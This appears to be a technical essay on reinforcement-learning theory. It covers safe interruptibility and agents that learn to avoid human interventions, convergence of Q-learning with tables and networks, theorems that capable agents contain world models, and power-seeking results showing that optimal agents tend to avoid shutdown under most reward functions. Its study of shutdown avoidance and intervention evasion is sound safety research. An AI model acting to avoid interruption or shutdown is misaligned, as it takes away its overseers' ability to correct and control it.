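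These grids do not distinguish empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy, but another experiment does. The agent chooses once among three arms that pay 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favours whichever arms the policy makes least likely. In 100 runs per algorithm, Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa put all their probability on the best arm and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put 65% on the worst arm and 2% on the best, and earned 0.55. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference only in later steps, and this experiment has no later steps. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, earned −0.54 and behaved unlike any of the others.

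### Why "on-policy" is the wrong restriction

An earlier explanation of such results used the standard textbook distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy from the actions of another.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) used this distinction to analyse a robot that people sometimes have to stop. The robot can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of the task, it has a reason to stay indoors. They therefore modelled an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather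 than an event in the environment. They call an algorithm safely interruptible if the agent eventually chooses as though nobody would interrupt it again.

They proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Their counterexample for Sarsa has a discount factor of 0.5. An agent that stays in the first state gets a reward of 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8. An agent that moves to the second state could get 1 per step, for a total of 2, but an interruption there can force it into an action with no reward. If the chance of interruption in the second state is at least 50%, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay.

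Leike and colleagues explained the whisky problem in the same way. Off-policy algorithms learn which policy would be best if the agent could follow it, but the agent can't do so after drinking the whisky. On-policy algorithms learn to adapt to the deficiencies of their own policy.

Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own current policy and still behaves like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the objective an algorithm satisfies in the limit predicts how it responds to modified actions, whereas the on-policy/off-policy distinction does not. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed an algorithm with the same update, "Safe Sarsa", to fix the original Sarsa.

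Calling virtual Sarsa off-policy, because the agent doesn't always execute what its policy selects, would make the older explanation fit all eight results in the table but not the three-arm experiment. There, empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy both learn from what the agent executes but end up with very different policies. A claim about interference should therefore specify the update target or the objective. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly over policies could easily be made safely interruptible. The evolution strategy's behaviour in Off-Switch suggests that at least some would need changes.

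### Settings that an algorithm's name leaves out

Even a claim restricted to Q-learning can be too broad. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, a policy-gradient method, on their grids. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, in which the target combines several rewards the agent actually received with an estimate of later rewards. The researchers reduced the number of steps to one because with three the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The drinking example shows why, since a two-step target for drinking is 1 plus the actual reward from the second action. This target averages 1 + 5 = 6, so the agent abstains.

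The action that the software records also matters. If it logs the action the policy chose instead of the one the agent executed, the stumbling becomes part of the transitions. "Finish" then gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability after a drink, so its entry settles at 5 and Q-learning values drinking at 6. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer could use this to get the desired behaviour in both grids, by treating the whisky's effect as a transition and the supervisor's intervention as a modified action. This works only if the interference depends solely on the current state and the policy's choice there.

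*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows how much the records matter in practice. In its setup, an expert can stop a policy during training, and it seems natural to record the stop as the end of the episode. In one experiment the researchers did this and set the fine-tuning reward to zero throughout. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Ending an episode early cuts off all later reward, which is enough to penalise whatever led to the stop.

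Interference can also change the behaviour of an agent that is not learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda et al., 2026) extends the modified-action process to agents that cannot observe the full state and so rely on a memory of what they have seen. In its simulations, a pilot or safety system temporarily took control of a drone. The drone's memory kept updating during the takeover, on a flight path that the policy did not choose, and the drone was more likely to collide after control was returned. The best of three redesigned memories cut these collisions by 74%. An algorithm may therefore teach an agent to disregard interruptions without making it reliable after an interruption ends.

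### What the convergence theorems require

The values of 11 and 6 are limits that the tables approach. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning on a modified-action process converges with probability 1 to the optimal action-values of the same process without modifications. The conditions are:

- There are finitely many states and actions, with a separate table entry for each pair.
- Rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. (The drinking example has no discounting, but it always ends after two steps, so this makes no difference.)
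- For each entry, the step sizes α lie between 0 and 1, add up to infinity, and have squares with a finite sum.
- The agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

The step sizes have to add up to infinity so that the algorithm can correct any starting error, however large. The sum of their squares has to be finite so that random fluctuations die out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. A constant step of 0.1 meets only the first, which is why the Q-learning cart's estimate kept fluctuating around 2.88. Langlois and Everitt used a constant step of 0.1 in Off-Switch because learning with decreasing steps was extremely slow there, so their theorem does not strictly cover those runs.

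Interference can make the last condition fail. If the environment replaces "finish" every time after a drink (p = 1), the algorithm never updates the entry for "finish" from its starting value. If that value is 0, Q-learning assigns drinking a value of 1 and the agent abstains. If it is 20, Q-learning assigns drinking a value of 21 and the agent drinks forever. Random exploration does not help, because the environment blocks the action however often the agent tries it. For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of interruption approach 1 only slowly.

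Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning if its policy also becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest estimate. Empirical Sarsa needs a further condition, because its equations may have no solution. One example has a single state, three actions and γ = 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The environment replaces action 3 with action 2 only when the policy is certain to choose action 3.

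If a policy divides its choices between actions 1 and 3, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so a greedy policy would always choose it. But once the policy always chooses action 3, the next executed action is always 2, and the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, which makes action 1 better. No policy is greedy for its own values, so empirical Sarsa has no policy to converge to.

### When a network replaces the table

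An algorithm that stores its estimates in a table can change one without affecting the others. Most real tasks have too many states for a table to be practical, so most systems instead use a neural network, in which many states share the same weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, warns that deep Q-learning does not automatically have the guarantees that hold with a table.

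A standard example with a single weight w shows what can go wrong. There are two states with one action each, and all rewards are 0, so the correct values are 0. The first state leads to the second, after which the episode ends. The estimate for the first state is w and the estimate for the second is 2w. The correct answer, w = 0, is therefore available. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an update in the first state gives

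w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

Each update raises w to move the first estimate towards the second, but this also raises the second, so the target moves further away. If all the updates are in the first state, w grows from 1 to about 2,200 in 100 updates. A table would store the two estimates separately. With the second held at 2, the first would settle at 1.8, and later updates in the second state would bring both down to 0.

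An update in the second state multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that learns from its own complete episodes visits both states equally often, so each pair of updates multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65, and w shrinks to 0. With small steps, the average update makes w grow only if fewer than one in six updates are in the second state. So whether w diverges depends on the data as well as the network.

Leemon Baird published the best-known example in 1995. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state, the training data covers the states uniformly, and the weights of a linear estimate grow without bound. This growth comes from combining estimates that share weights, targets that contain other estimates, and data from a policy other than the one the algorithm is learning about. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later called this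 combination the "deadly triad". Baird also proposed an algorithm that converges, but to a different solution. A convergence proof for a repaired algorithm therefore doesn't show that the agent will behave like the table-based version.

In the linear case, a convergence claim evidently can't cover every algorithm that solves the same equation. Lee and Lim (2026) note in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the equation linear Q-learning is meant to solve may have no solution or several. They compare Q-learning with a second procedure that aims at the same solution but recomputes the best-fitting weights from scratch each time. In one of their examples, Q-learning reaches the solution in a single step while the other procedure diverges. In another, the other procedure converges while Q-learning multiplies its error by −4 at every step because its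 step size is too large, which a smaller step size would fix.

### How much recent theory recovers

One line of work leaves linear Q-learning unchanged and restricts how the agent gathers data. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) proved convergence with probability 1 for a fixed data-gathering policy under certain conditions. According to Liu, Xie and Zhang, in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025), these include a strong assumption that the policy is already near-optimal. Liu and colleagues drop that assumption. Their agent takes some random actions and otherwise favours actions with high estimates, and this preference stays mild even if the weights become large. Building on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, they prove that the expected squared size of the weights falls at a known rate until it is below a fixed bound.

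This does not conflict with the one-weight example, in which someone else chose the data. Liu and colleagues also prove a much stronger result for tables, where the estimates converge to the optimal values. Bounded weights may keep changing, and the agent's preferred action can change with them. In the drinking example, the weaker theorem would rule out infinite estimates but would not determine whether the agent drinks.

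Lee and Lim give a condition for full convergence. On average, each update multiplies the error in the weights by a matrix that depends on the current estimates. They compute the fastest growth in error that any sequence of these matrices could produce. If the error shrinks even in this worst case, the solution is unique and the average update converges to it exponentially fast. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because real training produces only some of these sequences.

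Practical systems usually rely on a target network, a copy of the weights that changes more slowly and supplies the estimate in the target. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of worst-case calculation to study when periodic or gradual copying makes linear Q-learning converge. A target network does not guarantee convergence. In the one-weight example, with data only from the first state, training against a frozen copy brings w to 1.8 times the copied weight, so each new copy is 1.8 times the last and w still diverges. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a variant that also truncates the estimates and is provably stable, with an error that depends on how well a linear function can fit the true values.

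Results for real networks require stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a 2023 theorem about the deep Q-network, the best-known combination of Q-learning with a neural network. The network's largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of stored experiences, provided that the network can represent the true action-values exactly. Designers can rarely check this, since they don't know the true values. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves exponential convergence for two-layer networks, including a version of Q-learning that rewards randomness in the policy, under a condition that keeps the training target from changing faster than the network can follow. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and continuous training, so it gives no guarantee for a network of finite width. *Optimistic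 Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) still reports a "wealth of open problems" in the theory of Q-learning, and describes the theory of actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value estimate together, as far stronger.

None of these convergence results covers modified actions, so the claim that Q-learning agents drink has been proved for tabular agents but has only experimental support for agents that use networks. Some of that support comes from Leike and colleagues, whose agents used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning ignored the modifications in those experiments and Sarsa adapted to them. This is good evidence about small networks in grids of at most ten by ten cells, provided that Rainbow's multi-step returns are switched off.

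## Claims about every agent that performs well enough

If the delivery cart reaches the market with probability p, its long route is worth 3.6p (with a discount factor of 0.9) and its short route is worth 2. An observer who knows the payments and sees an optimal cart take the long route can therefore infer that p is at least 0.56. This inference only uses the fact that the cart performs well, so it holds whether Q-learning, an evolutionary search or a human programmer produced the policy.

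A claim about every agent that performs well enough has a competence condition but doesn't restrict the algorithm, the network or the training history. The hope is that good performance alone implies something interesting about the agent. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this theorem shows only that certain agents have deterministic policies. Even a policy that takes the same action in every state would then count as a model. They prove instead that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error.

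### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward or discount factor. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward, and it is goal-conditioned, meaning that its policy maps the goal and the history so far to an action. The simplest goal is to reach any of a set of state-action pairs now, at the next step or at any time in the future. Simple goals can form a sequence, and "or" can join several sequences into a composite goal. For example, a robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

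The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible policy. For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If the best policy gets the machine repaired or reported 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time.

Theorem 1 covers deterministic agents that observe the full state of a finite environment. The environment must have at least two actions, transition probabilities that stay the same over time, and some way to get from every state to every other. From the policy alone, one can then compute an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p such that

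|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.075 at n = 101. Greater depth can offset almost any failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.1 needs a depth of about 225 to lower the bound to 0.05, and one with δ = 0.9 needs about 2,000.

### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose the cart can leave its garage by the left or the right gate, and the choice makes no difference to the trip. It receives a composite goal with two incompatible halves, and its choice of gate commits it to one of them. It can leave by the left gate and then reach the market at most k times in its next five long trips, or leave by the right gate and then reach the market more than k times in its next five long trips.

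The cart can always return to the depot, so it can complete all five trips, and nothing it does between trips changes its chances. The number of arrivals X therefore has a binomial distribution. The best possible chance of success is P(X ≤ k) after the left gate and P(X > k) after the right gate.

With p = 0.8 and k = 3, these chances are 0.26 and 0.74, so an optimal cart leaves by the right gate. With k = 4 they are 0.67 and 0.33, so it leaves by the left. The observer raises k from 0, sees the cart switch gates at k* = 4, and estimates p as 4/5. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since an optimal cart would switch at 4 for any p between about 0.69 and 0.87, a range that narrows with more trips.

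A cart with a failure rate above 0 can switch at the wrong place, but not far from the right one. It may choose the left gate only if P(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ)P(X > k), and the same rule applies to the right gate with the two probabilities swapped. At the switch, P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) must therefore both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.47 for δ = 0.1. For N trips, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality then puts k* within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the mean, Np. Dividing this distance by N bounds the error in p̂. A goal with N trips has depth 2N + 1, because the gate is one sub-goal and each trip adds two. Substituting this depth gives the bound in the theorem.

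The bound is weak for rare events. For p = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it is 0.015, which is larger than p. Depth 101 allows 50 attempts, and the chance that the event never happens in them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. An optimal agent therefore bets on "at most 0" from the start, as it would if the event were impossible. So an agent can meet the condition on these goals without distinguishing a 1% risk of catching fire from no risk. The bound falls to half of p only when the depth reaches about 880.

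### An experiment with agents that already had models

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of maximum depth 10 to 600. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least-trained agents at depth 10 and 0.031 for the most-trained agents at depth 200 and above. For the least-trained agents, greater depth reduced the error only to 0.155.

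These errors are averages over all combinations of state, action and outcome, and can be compared with the error of a model that sets every probability to 0. If the averages include impossible outcomes, that model has a mean error of 0.05, and only agents with about 4,000 steps or more did better. If they include only possible outcomes, its mean error is at least 0.2, and all the agents did better.

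At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. In the simpler procedure, an agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, so a small error in its belief can produce a high failure rate. Suppose p is 0.5 but the agent believes it is 0.52. Offered 50 successes in a row or 45 failures in a row, it chooses the successes, which are 32 times less likely. Its failure rate on this goal is 0.97, although its belief is off by only 0.02. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

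Each agent was model-based, although the procedure used only its policy. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent is already known to have. For model-free agents, the claim depends on the proof.

### Agents that fall outside the condition

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a cart trained for a single reward, however well it performs, because the cart isn't a goal-conditioned agent. The cart's choice of route showed only that p was at least 0.56. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can carry at most 20 × log₂5 ≈ 46 bits of information, while the environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities. One policy for one goal can't determine them all, so the theorem uses many goals.

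Many goals are still not enough if they are all immediate. Theorem 2 shows that if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these situations at the next step", its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability. To be at the market next, the cart only needs to know which route is more likely to get it there, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no set of choices can rule out any value of p. The agent's choices do show that the chosen action makes an outcome at least as likely as any other action would, but not how likely the outcome is.

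The paper first appeared as *General agents need world models*, and its lay summary included the claim that there is "no capability without understanding". If understanding means knowing the transition probabilities, Theorem 2 is a counterexample, because its agents perform their own tasks perfectly without needing to know them.

The conditions on the environment exclude a cart that can break down beyond repair, because no state would be reachable after that. They also exclude a road that gradually deteriorates. A finite environment can still be too large for anyone to carry out the procedure. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to estimate, each with its own series of queries, and a game such as Go has vastly more.

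### Agents that randomise

The theorem assumes a deterministic policy because a random one can meet its condition without any knowledge of p. An agent that chooses its gate by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time, whatever p is. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this agent meets the condition with δ = 0.5 on these goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the result survives for randomising agents if δ is below 0.5. With N attempts and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the bound becomes

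|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is 0.12 at depth 101. At depth 11 it is 0.59, which is useless because an estimate between 0 and 1 cannot differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents need to succeed only at composite goals with two sequences each. For δ below 0.5, the error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n. But these goals are again runs of successes and failures. With p = 0.5, even the best policy achieves 50 successes in a row about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so nobody could check by counting whether an agent comes within 10% of that. The original proof's condition is much easier to test, despite its more complicated goals, because the better half of each goal always has at least a 50% chance of being achieved.

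*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the failure rate on every goal with the average failure rate over the goals used in the proof. This average is closer to what evaluators measure, and it allows for agents like those in the experiment. But the error bound then includes a term at least as large as the average failure rate, and deeper goals do not reduce that term.

### When the agent can't see the full state

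Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it sees only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomising agents still holds, even in environments where every state looks the same, provided that the goals refer to the true states. An optimal agent for the proof's goals needs knowledge only to choose its first action. After that it can move at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually make all the required attempts, though it may not notice when it has achieved its goal. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking time.

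The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. When every state produces the same observation, an agent can be optimal for every such goal without knowing any transition probability.

Nayebi uses bets to get a positive result for observations. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and an outcome, such as taking the long route and then seeing the market. The agent bets for or against the outcome. If the outcome has probability 0.8, the right bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. An agent that bets wrongly one time in ten wins 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less often than the best possible agent. A limit on the average shortfall therefore limits how often the agent bets wrongly, except when the outcome is close to a coin flip, because a wrong bet then wins almost as often as the right one.

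These bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, since 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same bet. To estimate the probability itself, one can offer the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of d, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 1%, this limit is 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. Adding more lotteries would lower the limit only slightly, because most of it comes from the shortfall.

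A similar argument shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose the road floods after rain, which lowers the cart's chance of reaching the market from 0.8 to 0.2, and the depot looks the same on wet and dry days. A cart that doesn't remember the weather has to bet the same way on both. If wet and dry days are equally common, its average shortfall is 37.5%, so any cart that does better must have some record of the weather. Nayebi compares internal variables that keep track of such conditions to "functional primitives of emotion", but here a single bit is enough. A cart that never has to bet on reaching the market doesn't need to remember the rain, which is why Nayebi calls necessity "task-relative".

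### What adapting to new environments requires

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a related result about agents that face changes in their environment rather than new goals. An agent that still performs well under a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, and an optimal agent must have learned an exact one.

Adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose a warning light on the cart comes on whenever the engine overheats. A transition model can predict both events without recording which one causes the other. This is enough for planning as long as the light stays connected. If a mechanic unplugs it, the agent has to know that an unlit light no longer means the engine is cool. Richens and colleagues make the same argument with two abstract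 variables.

The stronger conclusion requires a stronger condition. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* notes that the assumed agent becomes less realistic as the set of changes grows. The same is true in Theorem 1 as the set of goals grows. There may be no real agent that meets a condition covering every composite goal of depth 101, although the proof uses only a small fraction of those goals.

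### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues state that Theorem 1 proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For the goals in the proof, an agent would not need to plan. It could store one number for each transition, the k at which it switches gates, and otherwise move at random. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 2,000 stored numbers would be enough. These numbers are a world model by the paper's definition, because dividing them by the number of attempts gives approximate transition probabilities. But the agent never combines them to predict anything or to find a route.

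One reply is that such a table works only for the goals used in the proof. The number of possible composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent of realistic size that succeeded at all of them could hardly have stored each answer separately. It would probably have to compute the answers from something like a model. This is plausible, but Theorem 1 doesn't prove it, and an argument that relies on it must also assume a limit on the agent's size.

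This distinction bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem supports this, within its conditions, if it means that nobody can train a broadly competent agent without its policy acquiring the information in a model. Brooks could accept the theorem and still reject the stronger reading, that the agent must represent the world explicitly and consult that representation.

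Another objection is that one can read a model into almost any behaviour. Leonard Savage's theorem lets one attribute beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough, and Richens and colleagues accept that one might attribute a model even to a purely random policy. They reply that their procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities, not just beliefs that would explain the behaviour. They also offer a version for subjective beliefs, in which the agent only has to perform well according to its own model, and the procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that one exists.

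Researchers can test more directly whether an agent uses a model by changing its network's internal representation of a state and checking whether its actions change to match. These experiments have found signs of planning in some networks trained without an explicit model. They can also find knowledge that Theorem 1 does not cover, because an agent with an accurate model but a poor planner may fail at most of its goals. Failing the competence condition is therefore no evidence that an agent lacks a model.

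## Claims about most goals an agent could be given

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function, so almost any rule about what optimal agents do has exceptions. For example, an optimal delivery cart drives to a scrapyard if it is rewarded only for getting there. A claim about most goals allows for such exceptions. The best-known claim of this kind is that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power.

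The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an influential version in 2012, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things, such as survival and resources, help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Critics replied that people who fear this behaviour are projecting human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses part of this dispute with proofs about what optimal policies do under most reward functions.

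### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can reach from state s under R. Averaging V*(s) over a probability distribution of reward functions shows how well placed an agent in s would be if it did not yet know its goal. Two corrections turn this average into power:

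Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the cart is at a crossroads. Turning left leads into a lane that ends at the scrapyard, and turning right leads to a junction with roads to three garages. Both journeys take equally long, and the cart stays permanently wherever it ends up. Only the scrapyard and the garages carry a reward, which the cart collects at every step it spends there. The four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The lane leads to an average reward of 1/2 per step, so its power is 1/2. At the junction, the cart can choose the garage with the highest reward. The largest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the junction's power is 3/4. Turning right therefore seeks more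 power than turning left. Power in this sense describes how many goals a position serves and need not involve control over anyone.

### Why three final states beat one

An optimal cart goes wherever the reward is highest. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each place is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best place is then a garage with probability 3/4, whatever the distribution's shape. But the cart's power at the junction depends on the distribution, and it equals 3/4 here only because the distribution is uniform.

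The symmetry argument does not need a distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. The scrapyard gets the highest reward in six of them, and a garage gets it in the other 18. Swapping rewards also shows this. Whenever the scrapyard has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with that of each garage in turn gives three new reward functions that favour a right turn. No two swaps produce the same function, so at least three times as many assignments favour the right turn as the left.

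Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say a right turn is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour turning right as strictly favour turning left. "Most" can therefore mean an even split, and it refers to a count of rearrangements, not a probability. For example, if a designer is certain to reward only the scrapyard, his cart will turn left, even though three of the four members of that reward function's orbit favour the right turn.

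The general theorem requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If the agent discounts the future, the whole paths have to match, which is a hard condition to meet. For example, if the garages are one step further away than the scrapyard and rewards are uniform, the right turn is optimal with probability 0.75γ, which is less than one half when γ is below 2/3.

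Delays along the way don't matter to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states and repeating cycles. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it when they can reach several other final states or cycles. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

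An action that leads to more power can still be suboptimal for most goals. Suppose one road leads to a junction that serves all three garages, and another reaches only two of them, but sooner. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ close to 1, the first road's junction has a power of about 3/4 and the second's about 2/3. But the second road is optimal whenever it reaches the best garage, which happens two times in three. Turner and colleagues use a counterexample with the same figures to show that "tends to seek power" and "tends to be optimal" are separate claims.

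### Agents that don't optimise

Trained policies are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each choice. It is retargetable from option set A to option set B if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every preference for A into a preference for B. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, each orbit (all the rearrangements of one parameter) contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. At least n/(n + 1) of the orbit then makes B at least as likely as A. For the cart, n is 3, so this fraction is 3/4.

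The table covers six procedures applied to the cart with rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0. For each procedure, it shows how many of the 24 assignments make the cart more likely to end up at a garage than at the scrapyard, equally likely to end up at either, or more likely to end up at the scrapyard.

| Procedure | Garage | Equal | Scrapyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose the lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
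| Choose at random, with weights of e to the power of the reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose at random among rewards of at least 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Choose at random among all four | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the scrapyard | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Only the last procedure is not retargetable, because changing the parameter does not affect it. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options has this tendency.

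This makes the result very general, but it also makes the word "seek" mean less. A cart that looks for the worst place avoids the scrapyard as often as one that looks for the best. A cart that chooses at random usually ends up at a garage without pursuing anything. The theorem counts outcomes, so claiming that an agent wants power requires further evidence about how the agent chooses.

### The argument from Montezuma's Revenge

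Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their theory with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game was very difficult for learning algorithms for a long time because rewards are so rare. At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump.

Suppose every first action except "down" is fatal. If the parameter assigns a reward to each first action and the agent takes the best one, it chooses a fatal action under four fifths of the rearrangements. If the parameter assigns rewards to later outcomes, most reward functions favour "down", because the agent can reach more outcomes if it stays alive. The game and the agent's ability are the same in both cases. Anyone making a claim about "most goals" therefore has to specify whether the goals concern actions or outcomes.

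Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that gets a reward for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the first room, since it can then be in other rooms with different points and items. If the agent chooses the best reachable screen, n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Most reward functions therefore lead it to leave the room.

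A learning algorithm also has to discover those screens. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the agent holds at the end. The deep Q-network explores too poorly to leave the first room under any weights, so changing the weights can't redirect it to another room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and learn to fetch a sword. If its agent stays in the first room with the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights makes the agent leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm that records promising places and returns to them, is probably even more retargetable.

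From this, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. The game supports the link between exploration and retargetability. Extending the argument to the real world is speculative, as they acknowledge. They also name three situations in which their results would not apply or would be of little concern: the agent's goals match human interests, its decisions are not retargetable, or its decisions are retargetable only over actions.

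### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the class from all reward functions to those consistent with the agent's training. This training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

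Now the agent enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Rearranging the rewards of states it never visited doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. If a goal makes shutting down optimal, Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent then does better by carrying on, because it can repeatedly collect a reward that shutdown gave only once. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data, which is at least 99% when n is 99.

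A state counts towards n only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the state and can then stay there, γ has to be above about 0.82. The full list of added assumptions is long:

- Training gives the agent a goal, which a reward function can represent.
- That goal is a uniformly random member of the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
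- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters. If every state gave a reward of −1, an agent that shut down would receive that reward only once instead of at every step, so shutting down would be optimal.

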